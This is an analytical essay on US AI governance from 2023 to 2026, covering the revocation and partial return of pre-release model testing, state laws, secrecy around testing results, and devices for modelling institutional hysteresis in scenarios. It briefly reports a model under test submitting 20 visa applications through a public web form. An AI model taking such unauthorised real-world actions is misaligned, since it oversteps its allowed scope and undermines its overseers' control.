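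The companies' case for a single national law is mostly about cost. At the panel Keith describes, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that states could define AI products differently and that small businesses would struggle most with this. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association assumed and nobody independent has checked.

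Critics answer that a national law could freeze the rules while the technology changes. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes a June 2026 House draft that would have preempted state laws for three years and put existing federal AI programmes into law. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that on 22 November governors of both parties asked Congress to leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children, and to take on the national and international risks itself.

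The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, has since moved toward the states' position. As Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026, the bill would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state frontier laws. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues add that her version would expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose when AI systems are helping to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

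The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Trump cancelled this threshold in January 2025, but it survived in state law and is now back in a federal bill. If the bill passed, the federal reporting duty would be set by statute for the first time and would be harder to revoke than Biden's was. Unlike under Biden's order, companies would also have to follow any stricter state rules.

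### The framework and the definition

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and reducing the risks of an AI system. NIST published it in January 2023, nine months before Biden's order, because Congress had asked for one in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Biden's order promoted the framework by telling NIST to write its companion on generative AI and telling the Homeland Security Department to work the framework into its guidelines for operators of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. The revocation removed those instructions but left the framework in place.

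The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended editing NIST's AI Risk Management Framework rather than abolishing it, by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Companies already use the framework to organise their own risk management. Because it is voluntary, they can keep using an older edition if they prefer it.

Unlike the framework, the companion on generative AI exists because of Executive Order 14110. In June 2025, five months after the order was revoked, Texas passed an AI law that can give a company a defence if it finds and deals with a violation itself while substantially following the companion. A Republican state thus gave legal weight to a guide that a Democratic president had ordered and a Republican president had, in a sense, disowned. The Texas law refers to the most recent version, though, so if the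 federal government rewrote the guide, the law would protect different practices.

The legal definition of AI has the strongest legal basis. The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* dates it to 1 January 2021. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. Congress enacted it in a large defence bill over Trump's veto, which was for unrelated reasons. Biden's order adopted this definition by reference without adding to it.

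Trump's September 2026 order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), relies on the 2021 law's definition of "artificial intelligence" to define "super intelligence". The full text in Hindustan Times does not change the wording of statutes. Trump could change the government's vocabulary in a day on his own, but he needs Congress to change the legal definition. He gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose wording for a new definition and address whether "super intelligence" should replace the older one altogether.

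A company that worked out in 2023 whether a federal law applied to its product can still use that answer until Congress acts.

### What the companies kept publishing

Two AI industry practices resemble what Biden's order required, but both began before it. One is the safety framework, in which a company says which abilities it would consider dangerous in a model, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. The other is the model report, often called a system card, which describes the tests a company ran on a particular model and the results. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, a month before the order.

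Biden's officials encouraged these practices by collecting voluntary promises from leading companies in July 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. By contrast, the compulsory reports went to the Commerce Department in confidence.

The months after the revocation are a small test of whether companies published model reports out of habit or because they had to. No American or European law required these reports from January until August 2025, when the European rules for general-purpose models began to apply. Companies mostly kept publishing them, but less reliably. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card some weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Such lapses could also have a simpler cause, since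 companies were releasing models faster and may have fallen behind on the paperwork.

Since January 2026, California has required a report with every new frontier model, so continued publication is no longer evidence that the practice could last without a legal requirement. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. Customers also read these documents, and a bank or hospital choosing between two models may well prefer the one that comes with test results.

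Promises about behaviour have held up less well. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The same version expanded the company's disclosure commitments by introducing regular risk reports and a published roadmap for safety work.

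A risk report takes some staff time, while a company that pauses could lose its place in the market. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and explain any important change, but it lets them decide what the framework says. A company can therefore lawfully remove a pledge to pause as long as it does so publicly.

The lost pledge is hard to attribute to the reversal of January 2025, because Anthropic made it before Biden signed his order and the order did not require it. A federal rule binding every developer might have made it easier for any one of them to pause, but Biden's order contained no such rule.

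### Which features went with survival?

Reporting duties and standards based in statute survived most often. The inventories, OMB's duty to issue guidance, the NIST framework and the definition of AI all rest on laws that Congress passed before Biden issued his order. Laws that only permit a reporting requirement don't protect it. The Defense Production Act allowed Biden to demand reports but did not require his successor to continue.

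Where there was no statute, duties and standards seem to have survived more easily if they took little extra effort. An agency can name its existing chief information officer as its chief AI officer, and a company can publish a system card from tests it was going to run anyway. The compulsory reports and the pledge to pause required more, and both are gone.

The computing threshold was protected because several jurisdictions adopted it, and no president can now remove it alone. If California repealed SB 53, the threshold would remain in New York's law. The effect of commercial use is the hardest to assess, because the NIST framework and model reports that companies find useful are also cheap and now backed by law. These features can't be soundly ranked, because there are fewer than a dozen elements to compare and several of the features usually occur together.

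A provision's fit with the new administration's aims may have mattered more to its survival than how well it was built. M-24-10 provided for both chief AI officers and a duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination. Neither rested on a specific statute, both had the same adopters, and OMB decided whether to keep them in the same document. OMB kept the officers, who could help agencies use more AI, and dropped the duty, which clashed with the new administration's views on diversity policy.

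Whether agencies keep their chief AI officers could eventually show which explanation is better. The positions have survived under a president who finds them useful, but no law requires them, and the officers' council expires in April 2030 unless OMB extends it.

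## Did the 2026 return to pre-release testing restore the earlier arrangement?

Executive Order 14409 restored presidential support for testing AI models before release, but not the 2024 arrangement. The National Security Agency (NSA) now decides which models the process covers, based on their hacking ability, and the public learns much less about the results.

Testing had never stopped, and the US testing centre had signed up three more developers the month before the order. The order added the president's backing and a formal process in which most of the authority lies outside the centre.

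### From 90 days to 30

On 20 May, Axios described a draft order with two parts, one on the government's own cyber defences and one on "covered frontier models". Under the draft, companies could voluntarily give the government up to 90 days to study a new model. The drafting had been convoluted and had exposed how divided the administration was over AI.

Trump called off the signing a few hours before it was due. According to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, he told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared it would hurt American companies competing with China. David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI czar, and others in the industry had lobbied against the draft.

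On 2 June Trump signed a revised version. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, lists two notable changes. The review period fell from up to 90 days to up to 30, where some industry officials had wanted 14. The Commerce Secretary also joined the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, which gives the testing centre's parent, NIST, an advisory role. (CyberScoop's account of the May draft already had NIST helping to define which models were covered, so more than one version may have been circulating.)

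Observers disagreed about how much Trump had given up. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* calls the new version significantly pared back. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, found it "almost exactly similar" to the text Trump had refused to sign. thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* quotes both Ball and the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who notes that even the clause ruling out compulsory licensing was already in the leaked draft.

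Ball is more accurate about the wording, but the shorter window matters in practice because ninety days is longer than some companies take to release their next model. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying a release.

### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order gave the lead agencies (the Treasury, the NSA and CISA) 60 days to set up the process. The NSA is the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks.

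The agencies had to develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase could mean setting the threshold, judging a particular model against it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both.

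The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model still under development is covered
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
3. help the government choose "trusted partners" that will receive the model early, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be some time before the public release. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

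The order also states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite the order as a reason to block a release, but the clause doesn't limit what the government may do under other laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes this as a 19-day shutdown under an export-control order.

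thezvi considers the framework compulsory in all but name, and a source told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). This is plausible, but no developer is known to have refused a review, so the consequences of refusing are unknown.

Chilson points out that the order also sets no deadline for the government to decide whether a model is covered or to give its views on trusted partners. The work received no new funding. De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, adds that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks that summer without any published rule on when the review period started or what would happen when it ended.

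### The halt to publication

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the testing centre. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the two White House officials most involved. Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on advanced models.

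Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing "to the extent possible". He argued that other researchers build on open findings, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek, one of which came out on 1 May, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

The first known objection to the missing reports came from Budd, a member of the president's own party, within a month of the order. This was almost seven weeks before Representative Ro Khanna's letter of 13 August. The Associated Press reported in November that Congress had started asking about the reports in August, which fits Khanna's letter but not Budd's earlier objection.

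The order did not require the halt. It classifies the benchmarking process, but the centre's own evaluations are separate and unclassified. Someone must have decided separately to stop the reports, and the administration has not publicly explained why. Khanna asked Commerce for its justification by 1 September, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre in November.

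Some findings still came out. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026) quotes a preliminary evaluation by CAISI and its British counterpart, which found that the safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna complained that the centre's latest work on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The halt therefore seems to have most affected reports about American models and reports on subjects other than security.

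### A framework that few people have seen

An official told Semafor that the White House had finished the testing framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House went over the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

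The order had not classified the framework, and outside observers expected to see it. A White House official told Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The companies had commented on a draft but had no copy of the final version. Axios reports that the White House did not let them scan or photograph it, so they were essentially relying on memory.

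Outsiders know about the framework through leaks. It covers only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, though sources told Axios that "state of the art" had no clear definition. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are excluded. They include Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Khanna considered a serious risk, but a voluntary American framework was unlikely to bring in Chinese developers even if it had covered open models.

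On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. The public knows about the review of OpenAI's Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention that OpenAI had submitted it. He called the process "productive".

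Some of this secrecy is arguably justified. If the government published its hacking benchmarks, attackers would learn what it worries about most, and companies could train their models to do well on those particular tests. De Mooy accepts that pre-release security reviews are reasonable and that some technical details should stay secret.

She argues, however, that the government can publish a threshold without publishing its methods. Export-control rules have long done this for encryption and computer chips. Under Biden's order, a company could work out for itself whether a planned training run would exceed 10^26 operations, whereas under Trump's it has to ask the government. Ball suspected that officials had classified the process to hide their failure to agree on anything better than Biden's number, but he offered this only as a bet.

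The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned about errors. If the NSA's director both sets and applies the standard, nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake in the standard or in how it is applied. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, check the evaluations. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. De Mooy put the number of organisations with early access at roughly 100 in August, and other organisations had no published criteria for how to qualify.

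### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the centre, did not sign. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

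In early December, officials and the companies agreed on some dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

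The accord could make companies more careful, but it doesn't replace government testing. A company can choose its own auditor and limit what that auditor sees. The AP reported that, as of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what part government testing would play if companies were also setting up their own evaluations and hiring outsiders.

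In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group that coordinates federal AI policy under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days to report to the president, so the deadline is in February 2027 at the earliest. Its subjects extend well beyond hacking to include biosecurity, energy, finance and water supply. The leaders named in the article come from intelligence, defence, consumer protection and federal personnel management, but not from Commerce or NIST.

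The force soon made its own demand, that AI companies disclose security incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported on 9 October that the administration would require this. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. None of the applications went any further. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that the force called reporting a national security obligation but did not specify any penalties.

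This "mandate" is probably not legally binding. The force's charter reportedly proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to report breaches, which would make little sense if they already were. Biden's reporting requirement at least cited a statute, the Defense Production Act.

### 2024 and late 2026 compared

| | 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary testing, plus compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary testing and a voluntary accord, plus a demand for incident reports with no stated penalty |
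| Testing body | AISI | The NSA decides which models are covered, and CAISSI has a role in testing |
| Risks covered | A broad range of safety and security risks | Cyber capabilities decide coverage, while CAISSI's mission also includes biological and chemical risks |
| Publication | AISI published some results | No duty to publish, and the centre's reports have largely stopped |
| Outside scrutiny | A public computing threshold and joint tests with Britain | A classified threshold and a private framework, though some joint work with Britain continues |

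The 2024 arrangement was less open than this comparison may suggest. The Congressional Research Service notes that AISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency and left out other leading developers. The compulsory reports to Commerce were also confidential. AISI published results because its officials chose to and the companies accepted it. Nobody outside had a right to the reports, so publication was easy to stop.

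The two arrangements also put pressure on companies differently. Under Biden, companies had a legal duty to report but could release a model whatever the testers found. Under Trump, they have no such duty, but the export-control order against Anthropic showed that the government could take a model off the market for almost three weeks. A company deciding whether to volunteer its next model for testing may therefore not regard the late-2026 arrangement as weaker, even though it is weaker on paper.

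### Rhetoric, Mythos or different aims?

The lasting effects of past policy could explain some of these differences. Trump returned to office promising to remove restrictions on AI. A former federal official told CyberScoop that this rhetoric had limited the administration's options, because it had spoken against guardrails and had no better word for what it now wanted to do. On this account, officials who needed a testing regime in 2026 had to make it look as unlike regulation as possible. That could explain the long denial of any licensing power, and perhaps why nobody revived the public threshold.

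But voluntary testing needs no such explanation, because testing was voluntary under Biden too. Opposition to licensing also isn't limited to Trump's supporters. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group that wants the framework published, also praised the order for trying to avoid a mandatory licensing regime. If the old rhetoric constrained the administration, it did so fairly loosely, since the administration still shut down Anthropic's models and called incident reports mandatory.

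It is also hard to separate Trump's rhetoric from his beliefs. He postponed the order in May because he feared it would slow American companies. This would be hysteresis if he was protecting his earlier promises, but he might still have believed what he said when he made them.

The reversal may also have had more practical effects. Senator Mark Warner said the order could not undo "the years wasted" on dismantling parts of the government's cyber defences, including CISA, which now has to help run the process. Damage to CISA may be one reason the NSA got the leading role, although a president who wanted classified tests of hacking ability would probably have chosen the NSA anyway.

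New circumstances explain the timing better. Axios reported in May that the strong hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had softened the administration's "full-speed-ahead approach". Sacks said the participants had agreed that the order should apply only to models with a meaningful jump in cyber capabilities, and gave Mythos as his example. This fits the focus on hacking, the choice of the NSA and at least some of the secrecy.

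The fear of helping hackers doesn't explain dropping findings about Chinese propaganda. The Kimi K3 evaluation also showed that a finding about offensive cyber ability could be published when the model was Chinese. But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because anyone can download and test Kimi K3, whereas a company that lends the government an unreleased model expects confidentiality.

Different aims can account for much of the rest. The Trump administration had narrowed the centre's work to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons in June 2025, well before Mythos, so the move away from broader safety questions can't have been a response to that model. The later narrowing of the test for coverage from those three subjects to cyber capabilities alone was probably a response to Mythos. The administration also wanted companies to release models quickly and wanted decisions made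 closer to the White House, and an unpublished process suits both aims.

Most likely, Mythos led the administration to change its policy in 2026, and the administration's own aims made the new policy different from Biden's. The rhetoric probably affected the wording more than the substance. These conclusions are based on press reports and a brief order, and the administration's internal records could prove them wrong.

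### What would separate the explanations

Drafts and internal messages would be the most direct evidence. If officials proposed a public threshold in spring 2026 and dropped it because it would have looked like Biden's, that would be a real effect of the reversal. If nobody proposed one, the administration probably didn't want it. Democrats will control the committees of both chambers from January 2027 and could ask for these documents. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will investigate the AI companies.

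If a model advanced as much in biology as Mythos did in hacking, the government's response would also help distinguish the two explanations. Adding biology to the coverage threshold soon afterward would support the explanation based on circumstances. If the threshold still covered only cyber capabilities a year later, the administration's aims would be the more likely cause.

Britain offers a rough comparison, since its institute tests similar models and its government had no reversal. If the institute keeps publishing results on models with strong hacking abilities, the abilities themselves can't explain why the United States doesn't publish its own results. But the comparison would not show whether the reversal or Trump's aims were the reason.

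None of this would settle whether hysteresis has occurred in the United States, because the conditions of 2023 had not returned by June 2026. There would be better evidence if a later president with aims like Biden's, and a similar budget and powers, tried to restore the 2024 arrangement and still could not after several years.

### Did the surviving capacity speed up the return?

The 2026 process moved faster than the one under Biden. Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023, and AISI reached its first agreements with developers ten months later. Trump's officials finished their framework within 60 days of the June order, and OpenAI had submitted Astra for review by early September, about three months after the order.

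Some of that speed had causes unrelated to what Biden left behind. Trump set a short deadline, Mythos added urgency, and a private framework takes less negotiation than a set of signed agreements. The NSA also had its own staff and secure facilities long before Biden had an AI policy.

The May agreements are better evidence that the surviving office helped. While White House officials were still arguing over the draft order, CAISI brought in three more developers, using an approach AISI had first tried in 2024. Semafor also reported that the framework was likely to mirror evaluations already under way. Reuters confirmed in October that the centre has a role in the framework but did not say how large.

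Some of the useful capacity developed after Biden left office. The former official who spoke to CyberScoop said the intelligence agencies had once needed "a lot of hand holding" from companies when they looked at a model, but now felt able to test one on their own. The official attributed this to the government's growing understanding of AI over five years, a period that includes more than a year of Trump's second term.

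The surviving capacity therefore probably saved months, but nobody outside the government can say how many. It would help to know how many of Astra's testers came from the centre and how many from the NSA, and whether the framework reuses the access and confidentiality terms from AISI's 2024 agreements.

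## How can a scenario make governance depend on its own history?

Suppose a scenario writer sets US policy to "hands-off" from January 2025 and to "testing" from January 2029. In a memoryless scenario, every institution resets on the day the government changes. The president who takes office in 2029 immediately has trained testers, agreements with developers and a working mandate. The scenario also removes all of these in January 2025, although the testing office and its agreements with two companies actually outlasted the revocation.

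If a scenario assumes that nobody has to rebuild anything after a reversal, a four-year reversal appears to remove exactly four years of oversight. Planners who rely on that scenario would see little reason to protect a testing body with a statute or long-term funding, since the next sympathetic government could restore it immediately.

### What published AI scenarios carry over

*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that a group of forecasters put online in April 2025, handles this better than its subject might suggest. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over AI research. Some of the institutions in it are inherited. For example, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with the British institute before deployment, but it counts only external releases as deployment, so it can use a powerful model internally without telling the institute. A writer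 who recorded only that the agreement had survived would miss that it achieves nothing.

The scenario has two endings, and the one in which the United States slows down contains a clearer case of governance depending on its own history. In October 2027, after a leak, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which votes 6–4 to slow down. In November the committee lets all its members read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI. By February 2028 the President has decided to race China again, but the committee and its rule on shared logs remain. A month later, that rule prevents members from secretly getting campaign advice from the company's latest model.

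In other respects, governance in *AI 2027* depends little on its history. OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees sympathetic to AI safety in May 2027, yet in October it quickly vets several dozen outside experts and ends up with more expertise than before. The Vice President also wins the 2028 election, so no hostile successor tries to dismantle the committee.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an official British set of five scenarios, deliberately leaves out how governance depends on its own history. It excludes any intervention by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios. That is sensible for its purpose, but a department using the set has to work out for itself what state its institutions would be in. The office also notes that the real future could move from one scenario into another, but it doesn't specify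 what would carry over. For example, allies share safety standards for the most capable systems in "Augmented Growth", while in "Take-Off" an arms race has pushed safety aside. If the world moved from the first to the second around 2029, a department would have to judge whether the people who had checked compliance with those standards would still be there.

Among the British scenarios, "Slow Burn" comes closest to describing an effect that outlasts its cause, and the effect is financial. A market correction in 2028 leads to investment cuts that have constrained safety research, although the market itself has mostly recovered by 2030.

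*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four futures that differ in how fast AI improves, from stalling to accelerating. The four do not differ in governance, so they do not test whether governance depends on its own history. A writer who wants to show a government dropping a policy and a successor trying to restore it will have to build the mechanism linking the two from scratch. Four devices can help, and they work best together.

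### A carry-over list

The simplest device is a list that the writer fills in wherever the policy stance changes. It starts from an inventory of what the outgoing policy had built or prompted, including offices, staff, agreements, rules and habits. The writer marks each item as kept, altered or lost, adds anything the reversal has newly created, and gives a reason for each entry. The result is the starting position for the next period. Part of the list for January 2025 and the months after it might look like this:

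| Item | Fate | What a returning government would find |
|---|---|---|
| Testing office in NIST | Kept | An office that still has no statute |
| The office's mission | Altered | Testing narrowed to security risks |
| Compulsory reports to Commerce | Lost | A draft rule and one completed survey |
| Duty to resist foreign regulation | Newly created | An extra duty to remove |

The usual mistake is to list only things that have names, such as an office, and forget things like a tester's feel for when a result looks wrong. Writers may also fill in the list once and never return to it. The US testing centre was still publishing reports on particular models in May 2026, more than a year after the reversal, but stopped soon afterwards. A writer who had marked publication as "kept" in early 2025 would then have had an outdated entry, so each entry needs a date for rechecking.

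"Kept" can also hide a slow decline, which a list of categories cannot express.

### Quantities that build up and run down

For anything that declines or recovers gradually, the writer can track a level from year to year:

next year's level = this year's level − losses + rebuilding.

A scenario writer can score evaluation capacity from 0 to 100, where 100 is a fully staffed and experienced team with good access to models. The writer sets a starting level and, for each policy stance, a yearly rate of loss and a yearly amount of rebuilding. If capacity stands at 60 and a hands-off government loses a quarter of it each year while adding 5 points, next year's level is 60 − 15 + 5 = 50. Repeating the calculation gives the level for each later year, which the writer can use to decide what the government is able to do when something goes wrong.

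With fixed rates, this rule always produces slow recovery and never hysteresis. Under the hands-off rates just given, capacity heads towards 20, the level at which a 25% loss equals the 5 points added. If a later government cuts the loss rate to 10% and adds 8 points a year, capacity heads towards 80 from any starting level. The gap to 80 shrinks by only a tenth each year, so it takes more than six years to halve. An observer in the fifth year might well call the damage permanent, but capacity will return to its old level if the government keeps the new rates in place.

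To produce hysteresis, the rule needs a further feature, such as rebuilding that weakens when little capacity is left.

It is safer for a scenario to track staff and access to models separately and let the weaker one limit what the government can do, because testing models before release requires both. Combining them into a single number is a common mistake that can hide large changes. In 2025 and 2026 the US testing centre gained access to more developers while losing some of its staff, and an average of the two could have stayed flat while both changed a great deal.

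### Two-threshold rules

Some changes in oversight happen all at once, such as when a government starts or stops requiring a review before release. For these, a writer can have oversight tighten when pressure rises to one level and loosen only when pressure falls to a lower one. The two levels might differ because of sunk costs or because the groups that benefit from oversight are organised, among other reasons.

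The inputs are a measure of pressure, the two thresholds and the state of oversight at the start. Suppose pressure runs from 0 to 10, and the government tightens at 7 and loosens at 3:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Oversight | Loose | Tight | Tight | Loose | Loose |

Pressure is 5 in years 1, 3 and 5, but oversight is tight only in year 3, when a crisis has recently passed. The output, a sequence like the bottom row, shows when a scenario should keep a rule in place after the event that prompted it has faded.

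Pressure has to be something observable, such as the number of serious AI incidents reported in a year or the share of voters who name AI as a leading concern. Otherwise the writer can set it to whatever level produces the plot they wanted. The rule can also create a cycle the writer didn't intend. If tight oversight prevents incidents, pressure falls, the government loosens oversight, and incidents return. That cycle is plausible, but the writer should include it deliberately.

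The American record so far supports at most half of such a rule. Mythos apparently pushed the administration towards testing in spring 2026, but nobody can yet tell how far concern about hacking would have to fall before the administration lost interest again.

### Branches labelled by history

The last device replaces the label "strong governance in 2033" with a record of how the country got there. If the government takes one of two stances, testing (T) or hands-off (H), in each of three presidential terms, there are eight possible histories, from TTT to HHH. The scenario writer works out the residue of each history, meaning what the next government would inherit, and merges histories whose residues match into a smaller set of branches.

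For example, suppose one term is long enough to build or lose a good testing team. Suppose also that Congress passes a statute only after two consecutive terms with testing, and that the statute then stays in force.

| Residue after three terms | Histories |
|---|---|
| Good team and a statute | TTT, HTT |
| Statute but a weak team | TTH |
| Good team, no statute | THT, HHT |
| Weak team, no statute | THH, HTH, HHH |

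The eight histories reduce to four branches. A memoryless version would have only two, because it depends only on the last letter. TTH and HHH both end with a hands-off government, but after TTH, a president who wanted to resume testing would have a legal mandate from the first day.

This device tends to fail when histories are merged, because each merger depends on a factual claim. Merging THT and HHT assumes that the first term of testing left nothing useful after the hands-off term. If the first team's methods were still on file, or some of its members were willing to return, testing would recover faster in THT, and the two histories should stay separate.

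A presidential term may also be too long a step. The Trump administration went from revoking Biden's order to backing pre-release testing within seventeen months, so a single letter for 2025–2029 would describe it badly. Two-year steps would help, but would produce 64 histories instead of eight.

### Checking for hysteresis

Once a scenario has some of these devices, its author can check whether it contains true hysteresis or only a long delay:

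1. Hold every outside condition fixed and run the scenario until its institutions settle. Record their state.
2. Apply the reversal for as long as the story requires.
3. Return every outside condition to its starting value.
4. Wait until the institutions settle again, and compare the two states.

If they match, the scenario shows slow recovery. A lasting difference is hysteresis.

The hard part is deciding what counts as an outside condition. The policy stance counts, and so does a budget that those in power choose each year. A statute is part of the state of the institutions, because it stays until somebody repeals it. If the writer restores the stance in step 3 but forgets the budget, the testing team will stay small for lack of money, and the scenario will seem to show hysteresis when it doesn't. AI progress never goes back to its starting value, so the simplest solution is to freeze it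 for the check and switch it on again for the scenario itself.

It can also be hard to tell how long to wait, because a system that changes by a fraction of a point each year may look settled long before it is. One cross-check is to run the scenario twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with very high starting capacity and once with very low. If the two runs eventually converge, there is no hysteresis in capacity under those conditions.

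### How a critical threshold produces it

A recent model of skill loss shows what has to be added to the update rule. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, studied workers and firms that rely on AI for tasks they used to work out for themselves. Capacity, z, runs from 0 to 1. It grows when people investigate problems on their own, an activity he calls exploration and writes as s, and it decays when they do not:

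rate of change of z = η × s × z^γ × (1 − z) − ρ × (1 − s) × z.

Here η sets the speed of rebuilding and ρ the speed of decay. The exponent γ determines how much rebuilding depends on the remaining capacity. Battu assumes that γ is greater than 1, reasoning that people need mentors, routines and some existing knowledge to turn practice into skill.

With his illustrative values of η = 4, ρ = 1 and γ = 2, capacity above zero stays constant when

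z × (1 − z) = (1 − s) / (4s).

If s is 0.85, the right-hand side is about 0.044, and two levels of z satisfy the equation, roughly 0.95 and 0.05. The upper level is stable. The lower one is a tipping point, and capacity that falls below it keeps falling, even though s is high enough to sustain a level of 0.95. As s declines, the two levels move towards each other and meet when s is 0.5. If s falls below 0.5, no positive level can last.

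Battu then raises AI assistance from zero to its maximum, which cuts exploration from 0.85 to 0.25, and later lowers assistance back to zero, which returns exploration to 0.85. If capacity has already fallen below the tipping point, it shows hysteresis by continuing towards zero even after exploration recovers.

The same structure could describe a government testing team. In place of AI assistance, put a hands-off policy that leaves testers with few unreleased models to examine, and let s stand for how much real testing they do. (The original version could matter too. Testers who let an AI system diagnose every odd result might lose skill under a government that fully supported them.)

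Scenario writers have reason to be cautious about borrowing the result, because Battu's numbers are illustrative and not estimated from data. At s = 0.85, a team would be trapped only after losing about 95% of full capacity, and nothing suggests that the US testing centre came near that. A team with less to do is easier to trap. At s = 0.6, his formula puts the tipping point at about 0.21, so losing about four-fifths of full capacity would be enough.

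The trap also depends on the assumption about γ. Battu notes that recovery is smooth if γ is between 0 and 1. In his equation, a team with no capacity can never gain any. But the US government had no AI safety institute before November 2023 and was testing unreleased models within about a year, partly because it hired people who had learned the work at companies. Adding a steady inflow of capacity from outside to the equation can remove the trap. At s = 0.6, an inflow of 0.02 per unit of time is enough.

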